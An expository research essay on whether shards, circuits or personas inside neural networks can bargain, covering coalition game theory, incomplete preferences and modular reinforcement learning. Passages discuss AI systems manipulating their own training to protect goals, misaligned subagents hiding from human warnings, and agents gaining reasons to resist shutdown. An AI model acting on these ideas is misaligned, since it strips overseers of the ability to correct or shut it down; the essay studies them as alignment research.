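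One part can therefore suppress another in an earlier layer, even though the logits are added together at the end. For example, the baby's juice-shard might suppress the adult-shard.

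## Can the parts of a neural network bargain, or only add their influences?

One part of a network can suppress another without any response from the part it suppresses. Bargaining is more demanding, because each part's behavior has to depend on what the other is going to do. If the baby drinks the juice first and then goes to the adult, this is a bargain between the juice-shard and the adult-shard only under five conditions:

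- Each shard has a stake in the outcome, so some plans are better for it than others.
- Each can withhold something. For example, the adult-shard can keep bidding against the juice, which leaves the baby dithering.
- Each has a prediction of what the other will do.
- Each acts on that prediction. The adult-shard stays quiet during the drink because it expects a turn afterward, and it would bid at once if it didn't.
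- Something makes the agreement hold once the juice is gone.

Adding logits requires none of this.

### Which parts could meet the conditions?

In a transformer, an attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, giving some tokens more weight than others. Its output can depend on what earlier layers have computed, so it can react to other parts of the network. But it has no preferences about outcomes and doesn't predict what another head would do in return for a concession.

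A learned feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that represents something, such as surprise or the presence of juice. It has no effect unless other parts of the network use it. A feature could represent a prediction that a bargaining part relies on, but it couldn't bargain itself.

A shard-like circuit comes closer to bargaining. Its bids favor certain outcomes, and it could make a concession by bidding less. If training had connected it to the agent's world model, it could also use that model to predict the other shards' behavior. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, a proposal for quantifying shard theory, leaves open whether shards have access to one another's plans, as a question for experiments. It also suggests that real reinforcement-learning agents may not be advanced enough to have commitment devices, which are ways of binding oneself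 to a later action.

A persona is a character that a language model can play, such as Luigi or Waluigi. It can have goals, anticipate another character's reply, offer a conditional concession and later refer back to the terms. But it may not be a separate part of the network, since largely the same weights produce every character. A model that writes both sides of a negotiation resembles a novelist whose characters bargain with each other, though the novelist's own motives may not be in conflict.

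| Condition | Attention head | Feature | Shard-like circuit | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in the outcome | No | No | Only in that its bids favor some outcomes | Yes, at least within the story |
| Something to withhold | Its output | No | Its bid | Its cooperation |
| Prediction of the other part | No | Can hold one for another part | If it can use the world model | Yes |
| Behavior that depends on the prediction | No | No | If training has produced it | Yes |
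| Reason for the agreement to hold | No | No | A learned habit | The written record, while it lasts |

Negotiation inside a transformer is even harder because, for each token, information flows only from the first layer to the last. A circuit in layer 10 can affect one in layer 11, but not the other way around. Two circuits could respond to each other a few times if each had components in several alternating layers. Otherwise, the results of the last layers can reach the first layers only through the token the model generates.

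### One loss for every part

The main argument against literal bargaining is that no part of the network is trained on a loss of its own. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers a single loss, a number measuring how bad the network's output is.

Suppose two parts add a and b to the logit of a rewarded option, and the only other option has a logit of 0. The rewarded option's probability is

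p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b)).

A small increase in either a or b raises log p at the rate 1 − p. If a is 2 and b is 1, then p is 95.3% and the rate is 0.047 for both. Training pushes both contributions up equally hard because it responds to the same error in the same output. In game theory, players whose payoffs are always identical may need to coordinate, but they have nothing to bargain over.

The parts still affect each other's training. Without the first part, p would be 73.1% and the push on the second would be 0.269, nearly six times as strong. The push is weaker with the first part present only because less error remains, though it can look as if the second part is leaving the work to the first.

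The same argument offers a simpler explanation for apparent deals. A baby that has been in many rooms with both juice and adults may have learned to drink first and visit afterward because that order brought the most reward. A single learned function could produce the whole sequence. If the network is one tightly connected circuit, a possibility that *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* takes seriously, it has no separate parts that could make a deal.

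A shared loss doesn't rule out conflict. Training may build one circuit in rooms with juice and another in rooms with adults. When both circuits activate in a new room, they push toward different actions, even though training used the same loss for every update. Circuits can therefore conflict without having payoffs of their own, but it is harder to see how they could bargain without payoffs.

### How training could produce something like a deal

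The shared-loss argument is strongest when a network learns from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, as Udell points out in *Shard Theory*, the agent's outputs often influence what it observes and learns from next. A circuit that influences those outputs can therefore affect its own future.

Suppose two circuits each gain one unit of strength whenever they are active and reward follows. Reward is equally likely when either is active, but one circuit also steers the agent toward rooms that activate it, so it is active in 30 of every 100 episodes instead of 10. It therefore gains strength three times as fast. Survival in training works somewhat like a payoff here, and credit assignment favors the circuit whose effects preserve its own influence, though nothing in the circuit represents that goal.

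If this steering reduced the agent's total reward, training would tend to weaken it, but only if the agent sometimes tried the alternative. Chan's example is a simple learning agent that starts with low expectations of every path and always takes the one it rates highest. Once a path brings any reward, the agent follows it forever and never discovers a better one.

The training that removes dithering can also produce turn-taking, in which one circuit stays quiet while the other acts. Both circuits then keep getting reinforced, and each may end up stronger than if the dithering had continued. The result works like a deal, although the circuits never negotiated. But it may not last if circumstances change. If one circuit stopped staying quiet during the other's turn, the other would respond to the change only if training had happened to build a response.

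A more capable model might influence its training deliberately. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo suggests that AIs could select or create their own training data, or persuade people to train them differently. They might also choose how to explore or think in order to affect the updates they receive. Udell proposes that people may do something similar by avoiding certain thoughts so that the brain's predictive learning can't strengthen them, but admits that this idea is underexplained.

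These methods would protect a goal from gradient descent and give competing goals something to bargain over. But a model with a single goal could use all of them too. So evidence that a model was manipulating its training would show that it had something to protect, but not that it contained several parties.

### How much agency do shard theorists claim?

Pope and Turner make the weakest claim. They compare most shards to thermostats and deny that shards have their own world models. A shared world model would help shards predict one another but give them fewer chances to bluff, since every shard could use the same forecasts.

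Udell makes the strongest claim but limits it to large shards. When large shards conflict with small ones that can't plan, Udell expects the large shards to bypass the small ones completely, so a simple juice-shard would never take part in the negotiation. Udell also thinks the research program as a whole will probably not succeed. Chan is not convinced that shards are the right level of analysis, partly because no one has a procedure for finding them. Chan was unsure how to identify one in a neural network, or even in Chan's own mind.

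Ngo complains that shard theorists give up the most useful part of the idea. Pope and Turner's post describes shards as "just" collections of smaller shards, and Ngo objects to the "just". Ngo thinks the interesting question is how simple heuristics combine into parts that increasingly pursue goals. For example, many everyday concerns for other people's welfare might combine into a utilitarian subagent that plans for the general good. Another critic also pointed to the gap between simple rules and rational negotiators.

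Turner agreed that the gap was substantial, but replied that shard theory is very much about how intelligence develops from smaller shards. Turner had stopped writing about the theory partly because experiments seemed more useful. The reply is a reasonable defense of the program's aims, but it doesn't fill the gap.

Ngo's position rests on three assumptions, and *Coalitional agency* gives an objection to each. The first is that an agent's goals are subagents that pursue their own interests with situational awareness, an understanding of their circumstances. Ngo concedes that it is speculative to attribute such awareness to parts of an AI when people still debate whether whole AIs have it. Ngo finds it plausible for high-level subagents, such as those for broad worldviews, but less and less plausible at lower levels.

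The second assumption is that the agent also has a goal of simplifying and unifying its goals, and that bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how they change. The objection is that gradient descent may change a network without the consent of anything inside it. Ngo answers that AIs may come to influence their own training. The third assumption is that outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behavior but do affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements. Ngo asks what would make such an agreement binding without outside enforcement.

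Outside incentives could give a subagent influence even if it does nothing. Ngo imagines a subagent that shares human values and could easily warn people that other subagents are misaligned. The others might make concessions to it even if it never gave a warning. In bargaining terms, the possibility of a warning makes disagreement worse for them. But they would have to foresee that it might warn people, which again requires awareness.

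Awareness may also distinguish subagents from other parts. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports that Ngo suggested in conversation that a part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness, which the notes interpret as responding strategically to its place in the wider world. The notes contrast this with a view they associate with the biologist Michael Levin, that there is no strict line between agents and other things, and that every agent consists of parts only slightly less agentic. Levin's view fits the idea that shards gradually become more capable, but only Ngo's criterion provides a test for when they can bargain. It excludes attention heads, features and probably most circuits.

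### Deliberation in writing

Many recent language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text gives them a channel that a single pass through the network lacks. The model can write down one consideration, read it back while computing the next words, and respond to it with another.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that reasoning models simulate a conversation among several perspectives. They collected answers to 8,262 problems in science, mathematics, logic and other subjects from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from four models without the same training in reasoning. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count signs of conversation in the text. At equal length, R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart DeepSeek-V3's to contain a question followed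 by an answer, 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views.

The judge also divided each text among its supposed speakers. In one chemistry problem it found five speakers, including a skeptical one that rechecked assumptions. To test the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of real debates with the names removed. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But all these transcripts had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how often the judge would find several voices in the notes of one person who kept changing their mind.

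In a second experiment, the researchers found a feature in the internal activity of a smaller version of R1 that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, all four conversational behaviors they measured became more common, and the model checked its results far more often. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute roughly a fifth of the improvement to checking and similar strategies, and the rest to a direct effect of the feature.

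They also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the puzzles, rewarding it only for correct answers and the right format. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. The model increasingly asked itself questions and set conflicting ideas against each other, though the training didn't directly reward either behavior. It hardly became more likely to reconcile those ideas. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model's approaches compete rather than combine.

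In a further comparison, models that first learned from dialogues improved faster than models that first learned from monologues about the same problems. At step 40, the dialogue version of Qwen had reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue version 28%. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, the accuracies at step 150 were 40% for the dialogue version and about 18% for the monologue version.

These experiments are good evidence that a conversational style can help a model reason, but weak evidence of bargaining. Every voice works on the same problem, and the reward depends only on the answer. A voice that proposes multiplication loses nothing if another solves the problem by subtraction, so it has no reason to demand a concession. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

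### Does the written debate decide anything?

Even a debate with real stakes would matter only if it affected the choice. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether two reasoning models had decided whether to use a software tool before they wrote any reasoning. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to predict the decision. Before the reasoning began, the probe distinguished the two decisions with a score above 0.9 on both models and both sets of tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These early predictions matched the probe's predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

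The researchers then added the difference between typical "tool" and "no tool" activity to the network. At its strongest, this push reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the task and the direction of the push. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally, the model explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

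In such cases the reasoning seems to justify a choice that something else has made. But the researchers kept applying the push while the model wrote, so they may have changed the reasoning as well as the initial leaning. The same push also reversed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when it reasoned than when it answered directly (62% against 29% in one setting). The reasoning therefore seems to have amplified the push, not just justified the resulting choice.

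*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model whose decision about whether to intervene does develop during its reasoning. When the model answered directly, a probe could read the decision almost perfectly from the start, with a score of 0.997. When it reasoned first, the probe did little better than a prediction from the text alone until near the end, when its score rose sharply. Information about the kind of intervention, by contrast, was clearest at the start. The model may therefore have identified the problem first and then used the reasoning to decide whether to act on it.

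The wording of a chain of thought is a poor guide to which of these is happening. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in a chain of thought at which the model has settled on its answer. In three models, "wait" and "but" were among the most common signs of reconsideration both before and after that point. Kim and colleagues' judge counted phrases like "Wait, that can't be right" as conflict between perspectives, so some of that conflict may have come after the answer was settled.

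### Telling a deal from a sum

An experiment could distinguish bargaining from adding by changing what happens if the parts fail to agree. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* describes a suitable agent that moves around a grid of rooms, with one shard that favors doughnuts and another that favors being thin. Suppose the agent has ten steps to divide between eating doughnuts and using a treadmill, and each shard values its activity at the square root of the number of steps spent on it. If the agent wavers until time runs out, it does neither activity.

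An equally weighted sum and the Nash solution both favor five steps of doughnuts and five of exercise. The experimenters then change the rule so that dithering earns the equivalent of four steps of doughnuts. Dithering is now worth √4 = 2 to the doughnut-shard and still nothing to the exercise-shard. The Nash solution moves to eight steps of doughnuts and two of exercise, where the product of the gains is (√8 − 2) × √2, or about 1.17. The sum still favors five steps of each. A softmax would make dithering somewhat more likely but would not change the odds between the other plans.

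The agent would have to understand the new rule without having been trained to divide its steps under it. Otherwise, reward could have taught it the new division. Even a correct shift to eight steps wouldn't prove that two parts had bargained, because a single planner could have learned to compute the Nash solution.

The experimenters would therefore also need to find and edit the doughnut-shard's prediction of the treadmill-shard's behavior without changing the treadmill-shard. Suppose the edited prediction is that the treadmill-shard will block any plan that gives it fewer than seven steps. Under the old rule, the doughnut-shard should give way, since three steps are worth 1.7 to it and disagreement is worth nothing. Under the new rule, it should hold out, since disagreement is worth 2. If the shards only add their influences, the edit should make no difference under either rule. If one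 shard merely suppresses the other, the effect should depend on how active the other shard is, which the edit doesn't change.

If a model reasons in writing, researchers could insert the false prediction into its reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) uses a similar method on a navigation model, replacing its reasoning with a fixed passage that recommends a right turn while keeping the images, instructions and weights the same. This is much easier than editing a circuit but a weaker test of bargaining between parts, because a single planner could respond to the false prediction in the same way as bargaining parts would.

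## When is a coalition of values stable?

When two values bargain, they either agree or fail to agree. With three or more, some can make a deal at the expense of the rest, and a value left out can then draw one of them out of the deal with a better offer. Ray and Vohra (2013) survey the game theory of such situations in *Coalition Formation* and define a coalition as a group that can coordinate agreements among its members while competing with everyone outside it.

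### Dividing control by majority

Suppose an agent has values for eating, playing and sleeping, and any two of them can decide how the agent spends a free day. If each starts with a third of the day, the eating-value and the playing-value can take half each and leave the sleeping-value with nothing. The sleeping-value can then offer the eating-value 60% of the day and keep 40%, which both prefer to what they have. Now the playing-value has nothing, and it can offer the sleeping-value half.

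This can go on forever. A division of the day belongs to the core of the game if no group could make all its members better off by acting on its own. Any pair can claim the whole day here, so a division in the core would have to give every pair at least 1:

e + p ≥ 1, e + s ≥ 1, p + s ≥ 1.

Adding the three conditions gives 2(e + p + s) ≥ 3, so the shares would have to total at least 1.5. There is only one day to divide, so the core is empty.

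Unequal voting power doesn't produce a stable outcome unless one value has a majority. If three values have 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes, any two can still outvote the third, so the game is the same as with equal votes. If one value has 60%, it can take the whole day, which is stable but leaves the others with nothing.

Vetoes also bring stability, but which divisions are stable depends on who has a veto. If only the eating-value has one, the only division in the core gives it the whole day, because under any other division it could join one of the other values in taking whatever the third had. If all three have a veto, every division of the full day is stable, including one that gives one value 98% and the others 1% each.

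An equal division can survive if changing it wastes enough time. If forming a new alliance wastes a third of the day in indecision, a pair can divide only the remaining two thirds, which is what two values already have under equal shares. Equal shares are also stable if all three values, by cooperating, produce the equivalent of at least 1.5 days, for example because a rested and well-fed agent enjoys playing more.

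The core accounts for only one objection at a time. A value with more foresight might refuse to help exclude the sleeping-value, because it expects the sleeping-value to win over its partner next. Ray and Vohra describe models with farsighted players, and distinguish permanent agreements from ones the players can renegotiate. A permanent agreement would end the cycle, but the first pair to form would keep the whole day. When agreements affect outsiders, permanence can also lock in a result that is worse for everyone than some alternative. Renegotiation prevents this only sometimes.

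Simple shards don't make offers, so this kind of instability threatens only shards that can bargain.

### A committee whose members must all agree

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes an agent in which every part has a veto. One member of a committee likes pepperoni on its pizza and the other likes mushrooms:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
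| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a swap if it benefits at least one member and harms neither. It will swap a plain pizza for any of the others, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

The committee doesn't prefer either topping and doesn't consider them equally good, a pattern decision theorists call incomplete preferences. If it considered them equally good, it would accept a free swap in either direction, and adding extra cheese to the mushroom pizza would make it choose that one. But the pepperoni member would still object. No single utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to score one topping higher or score both the same. Still, nobody can exploit the committee by charging it for a series of swaps that ends where it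 began, because it never accepts a swap that harms a member.

Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension. It is two in the pizza example. It is three when there are three toppings and the agent's only preference is that adding a topping is always an improvement. An agent with infinitely many options may need infinitely many members.

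Committees can also represent preferences that depend on the past. Wentworth gives the example of a traveler who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Treating "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states removes the apparent inconsistency. The traveler can't swap one state for the other, so the preferences between them are incomplete. Similarly, what a financial market as a whole will buy depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which depends on earlier trades. A market therefore generally has no utility function, even though it is hard to exploit.

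This argument is about how to describe behavior. Being able to represent an agent as a committee is no evidence that the agent contains one, just as Lee and colleagues could fit invented values to almost any distribution. Wentworth hypothesizes that people approximate such committees, and suggests that a complete map of a brain's connections could one day test this by revealing one optimizer or several.

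The committee protects weak values from losses, because even the weakest member can veto a change that would leave it worse off. But these vetoes also preserve whatever the agent started with. If the committee starts with a pepperoni pizza, the member that wants mushrooms gets nothing until someone offers a pizza with both toppings.

### Trading vetoes in advance

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued against the committee model, which Wentworth had earlier supported. They argued that a committee's members can do better by agreeing to a contract in advance, possibly a randomized one, and that this contract turns the committee into a single utility maximizer.

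A version of the pizza example shows how this can happen. The committee is about to receive a small pizza, with equal chances of pepperoni and mushroom. If it gets the small mushroom pizza, it can swap it for a large pepperoni one. If it gets the small pepperoni pizza, it can swap it for a large mushroom one. Each member values its own topping at 1 on a small pizza and 3 on a large one, and the other topping at 0. Before the pizza arrives, the members expect these utilities:

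| Plan | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept only the swap for pepperoni | 2 | 0 |

If the members wait until the pizza arrives, one of them will veto whichever swap is available. If they instead agree beforehand to accept both swaps, each triples its expected utility. Under this contract, the committee acts as though it preferred large pizzas to small ones, including large pepperoni to small mushroom, between which it previously had no preference.

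Randomization helps when one topping is more likely than the other. Suppose the small pizza has a 75% chance of being mushroom. Refusing both swaps gives the pepperoni member an expected utility of 0.25 and the mushroom member 0.75. Accepting both gives them 2.25 and 0.75, so the mushroom member has no reason to agree. But if the committee accepts the swap for the large pepperoni pizza only two times in three, the pepperoni member expects 1.5 and the mushroom member 1, so both do better than if they refused both swaps. A single agent that gave the mushroom member's utility three times the weight of the other's could follow the same plan. It would value the small mushroom pizza at 3 × 1 and the large pepperoni one at 1 × 3, so it would be willing to randomize between them.

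Under such a contract, a weak value gives up its veto in return for a fixed weight. This can be a good exchange on average, but the value that favors mushroom can no longer stop the agent from giving away the small mushroom pizza.

### Can the gaps survive?

The dispute matters in practice because some researchers hope that incomplete preferences will keep AI agents willing to shut down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent could prefer doing a job well to doing it badly in the same amount of time, but it wouldn't prefer a long trajectory to a short one. If contracts like those Wentworth and Lorell describe filled in the missing preferences, the agent might gain a reason to resist shutdown.

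Thornley replied that the problem comes from a myopic veto rule, under which the agent looks only at the next step and never exchanges what it has for something incomparable. An agent with the same incomplete preferences could plan ahead instead.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a rule for choosing when an agent can't compare some of its options. The agent compares whole plans and rules out any plan that is worse than another by its own preferences. It may then choose any remaining plan, as long as it doesn't later switch to one it had already ruled out. Suppose the agent has a large pepperoni pizza, which it could swap for a mushroom pizza and then for a small pepperoni one. If it can't compare the mushroom pizza with either pepperoni pizza and swaps freely, it could end up with the small pepperoni pizza, which is worse than the one it started with. Petersen's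 rule excludes this plan at the outset. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never knowingly accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. Incomplete preferences therefore don't have to make an agent exploitable or wasteful.

However, Petersen's rule still allows the trades that Wentworth and Lorell predict. In the example with equal chances, refusing both swaps is worse for both members than accepting both, so an agent that chose a plan by the rule and kept to it would never refuse both. It could accept both, as the contract requires, or accept only the swap for pepperoni, which would leave the mushroom member with 0 instead of the 0.5 it could expect with a veto. The rule protects the agent as a whole from sure losses, but not each of its values.

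In the comments on the post, Wentworth objected that the rule only moves the problem to the agent's first choice. Several plans are acceptable before that choice, but afterward the agent behaves as though it had complete preferences favoring the plan it picked. Petersen answered that choosing an option doesn't show a preference for it. If a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water walks toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up. But the mule could just as well have gone to the water, and next time it might. Petersen also considers an agent that discovers new options along the way, which may have to choose one option over another even though it can't compare them. But if its options fall into separate groups, such as types of food and types of drink, at least one option from each group always remains acceptable.

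Another commenter pointed out that planning ahead can lead an agent to cross a gap deliberately. Suppose it has a small pepperoni pizza, which it can swap for a mushroom pizza, and it can then swap the mushroom pizza for a large pepperoni one. It prefers the large pepperoni to the small, so it always makes the first swap, even though it doesn't prefer mushroom to small pepperoni.

Petersen seems right that the agent's preferences remain incomplete, and Wentworth seems right that this may not matter if the concern is what the agent does after it has chosen a plan. More importantly for values that bargain, Petersen concedes that the theorems are about a single agent with gaps in its preferences, not a group of subagents, and regards collusion between subagents as a major obstacle to building such an agent out of them. Thornley relies on more than incompleteness. The 2025 paper proves that,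 together with other conditions, the proposed preferences lead the agent to maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is, so it has no reason to give anything up to change those probabilities.

### Influence that follows predictions

The contract in the pizza example permanently fixes the members' weights. If the members disagree about what will happen, they can do better with weights that change.

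*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with two people, Alice and Bob, and a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the color of the cake, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

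A robot with fixed weights can't give Alice and Bob an expected utility of 27 each. If Alice's weight is below a third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake, whatever its color. If her weight is between a third and two thirds, it always splits the cake, and if her weight is above two thirds, it gives Alice the whole cake. At the boundaries, the robot is indifferent between two divisions. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that even then, either Alice or Bob expects less than 27.

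Critch proves that if a plan can't be improved for one party without making the other worse off, the robot following it must calculate each party's expected utility using that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gave a 90% probability to the cake being red while Bob gave 10%. If the cake is red, Alice then has 90% of the influence. If they had instead given probabilities of 60% and 40%, a red cake would raise her influence only to 60%, and the robot would still split the cake.

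Small differences in accuracy add up. Suppose something happens on 60 of 100 days, and one party gives it a 60% chance each day while the other gives it 50%. The first party's weight relative to the second's is multiplied by 1.2 on each of the 60 days and by 0.8 on each of the other 40, so equal starting weights become about 88% and 12%. A value could therefore lose most of its influence because it came with a slightly worse model of the world, without any evidence that the value itself was less worthwhile.

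The theorem concerns people who build a machine together, but Critch suggests that it might also describe one person with several outlooks. As observations shifted influence toward one outlook, the person might experience the change as "finding an answer" to a moral question.

Shards fit this picture less easily because, according to Pope and Turner, they share one world model. Parties with the same beliefs always assign the same probability to what happens, so their weights never change, and the theorem reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum. Influence would shift between shards in this way only if they made different predictions.

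The result also doesn't determine the starting weights. A plan that serves Alice alone satisfies the theorem, because any improvement for Bob would make her worse off. Critch notes that a full theory would have to consider what each party could get without a deal. It would also have to account for parties that exaggerate their alternatives or misreport their beliefs.

### A constitution for subagents

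Ngo's theory of coalitional agency starts from much less ideal bargains than this, and their results depend heavily on history. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo suggests that even "dumb" subagents could keep significant influence after others become far more intelligent, because they secured it earlier. Childhood goals, for example, still influence many adults. This is more hopeful for weak values than Chan's summary of shard theory, in which agentic shards seize power.

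Ngo adds that a smarter agent gives up little by respecting its earlier selves' wishes, because it has more resources, and that it can also find more bargains that benefit everyone. Having more resources makes it easier for the agent to honor an old bargain, but doesn't give it a reason to do so.

Locking in a goal is also difficult because an agent's concepts change as it learns. Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is for their soul to reach heaven, but who later concludes that neither souls nor heaven exist. The goal must then either disappear or become something else, such as avoiding torture while alive. A subagent that kept its formal share of influence could still lose out if other subagents controlled how its goal was reinterpreted.

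In 2025, Ngo proposed that subagents would bargain over procedures rather than outcomes, since they can't foresee every situation the agent will face. Different decisions would have different procedures, chosen so that each subagent does best by being honest:

- A prediction market would set the agent's beliefs. Subagents would buy and sell shares in claims about what will happen, and profit when they were right.
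- An auction would select its plans. The highest bidder would carry out its plan and receive the resulting reward, so it would lose by bidding more than it expected to earn.
- A vote would settle its values. A market can't do this, because no later observation reveals which value was correct. Ngo favors a random ballot.

Ngo interprets Critch's theorem as support for markets, because both give more influence to whoever predicts well. Under Critch's rule, however, a value paired with poor predictions loses control over the agent's goals as well as its beliefs. Ngo's arrangement includes a separate vote, which such a value could keep even if it lost money in the market.

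One commenter questioned whether the constitution was necessary, arguing that parties that merge should want a plan that nobody can improve for one of them without harming another. If the parties share the same beliefs, every such plan maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. This argument assumes that the parties can trust each other, which Ngo doubts. His doubt is a good reason to study procedures, but nobody has shown that bargaining subagents would settle on these three procedures, and Ngo calls the work vague and tentative. *Coalitional agency* also raises the practical problem that organizations tend to decay when every part has a say in every decision. Giving each subagent a clearly defined area of responsibility might prevent this.

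### What enforces a deal inside one agent?

Ray and Vohra set enforcement aside and assume that a coalition can carry out whatever it has agreed on. Critch's parties give control to a machine whose policy they both know. But no third party enforces agreements between values inside one agent, and a subagent that loses a coin toss or gets the wrong pizza has good reason to back out.

Ngo doubts that the parties' predictions of one another will be enough. Earlier versions of an agent are usually too unsophisticated to predict whether later versions will keep a promise, and later versions may face enormous pressure to break promises based on mistakes. *Coalitional agency* suggests that a kind of symmetry could help, since an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. An agent that trusts itself can make many useful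 plans that would otherwise fail, so agents might converge on keeping their commitments.

This reasoning works best for values that expect to lose control sometimes. Suppose two values take control on different days, and each gets utility equal to the square root of its share of the day. If they always split the day equally, each gets √0.5, or about 0.71, every day. Without a deal, whichever is in control takes the whole day and gets 1, while the other gets 0, so a value in control half the time averages 0.5. If breaking the deal ended it for good, the value that broke it would gain 0.29 today and lose 0.21 on average each later day. Its expected losses would exceed its gain within two more days.

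A value in control 80% of the time averages 0.8 without a deal, so it would reject an equal split. Getting 64% of every day would be worth the same to it, since √0.64 is 0.8. It would therefore gain from any deal that gave it more than 64%, which means the weaker value could get almost 36%. If the stronger value is in control 99% of the time, the weaker one can get no more than about 2%. If the stronger value never expects to lose control, it has no reason to share.

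As in Ainslie's game, the deterrent requires memory and foresight, which simple shards lack. A trained habit of taking turns requires neither, and could protect a weak value even from a permanently stronger one, as long as training kept reinforcing the habit.

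## What happens when agents are built from separate value modules?

Researchers can build agents whose parts they already know, although nobody has a procedure for finding the shards in a trained network. In modular reinforcement learning, a designer divides an agent into modules, gives each one its own reward signal, and adds an arbitration step that picks one action when the modules recommend different ones. Researchers can use such agents to directly compare ways of combining values.

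### Modules and their action values

*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses the example of a rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. The food module receives a reward of 1 when the rabbit eats and −0.1 at all other steps. The wolf module receives −1 when the wolf catches the rabbit and 0.1 at all other steps.

Each module learns a Q-value for every action, which estimates the total reward, by the module's own signal, that will follow if the agent takes that action now. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

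Dividing the agent makes learning easier. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any of the 25 squares, so a single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 possible situations. The food module needs only the positions of the rabbit and the food, and the wolf module only those of the rabbit and the wolf, so each faces 25² = 625.

### Adding values or obeying one module

A common arbitration method adds up the modules' Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Nathan Sprague and Dana Ballard called this "greatest mass". Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars proposed an equivalent method in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the idea to the video game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Every pellet, fruit and ghost has its own module, and touching a ghost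 brings a reward of −1,000.

In *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995), a single module chooses the agent's action. Each module proposes the action it rates highest and attaches a weight, and the agent takes the action with the highest weight. Each losing module then compares the value it predicted for its own action with what followed from the winner's action, and moves its weight toward the difference. The winner's weight doesn't change. Over time, control in each situation goes to the module that would lose the most if another module chose the action.

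Humphrys illustrates the rule with two modules and two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First module | 1.1 | 1 |
| Second module | 0 | 0.9 |

If the agent followed the module with the highest Q-value, it would take action 1. Under W-learning it takes action 2, because the second module would lose 0.9 from action 1, while the first would lose only 0.1 from action 2. Adding the values also favors action 2, by 1.9 to 1.1. W-learning and adding can disagree when there are more modules. If one module would lose 0.9 from action 1 and three others would each lose 0.4 from action 2, adding favors action 1 because the three smaller losses total 1.2. W-learning still takes action 2, so it can protect one value from a large loss even when the smaller losses to other values add up to more.

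Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, tested several methods on a simulated house robot. The robot had to pick up dirt, recharge, put out fires, follow strangers and keep out of the family's way. It earned these average scores per 100 steps:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One learner with a single combined reward | 6.3 |
| W-learning | 13.4 |
| A switch that learns which module to obey | 13.6 |
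| Obeying the module with the highest Q-value | 15.3 |

For comparison, Humphrys estimated that a hand-written program with a strict order of priorities could score 8.6. W-learning also needed only about a six-thousandth as much memory as the learned switch.

The simplest modular method scored highest, even though it chooses badly in the two-action example. Humphrys explains that the house contained few such conflicts. If a small detour makes little difference to one module, the two targets usually lie in similar directions, so the other module gains little from it either. In a later chapter, *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, he still expects methods that limit the worst loss to do better in general.

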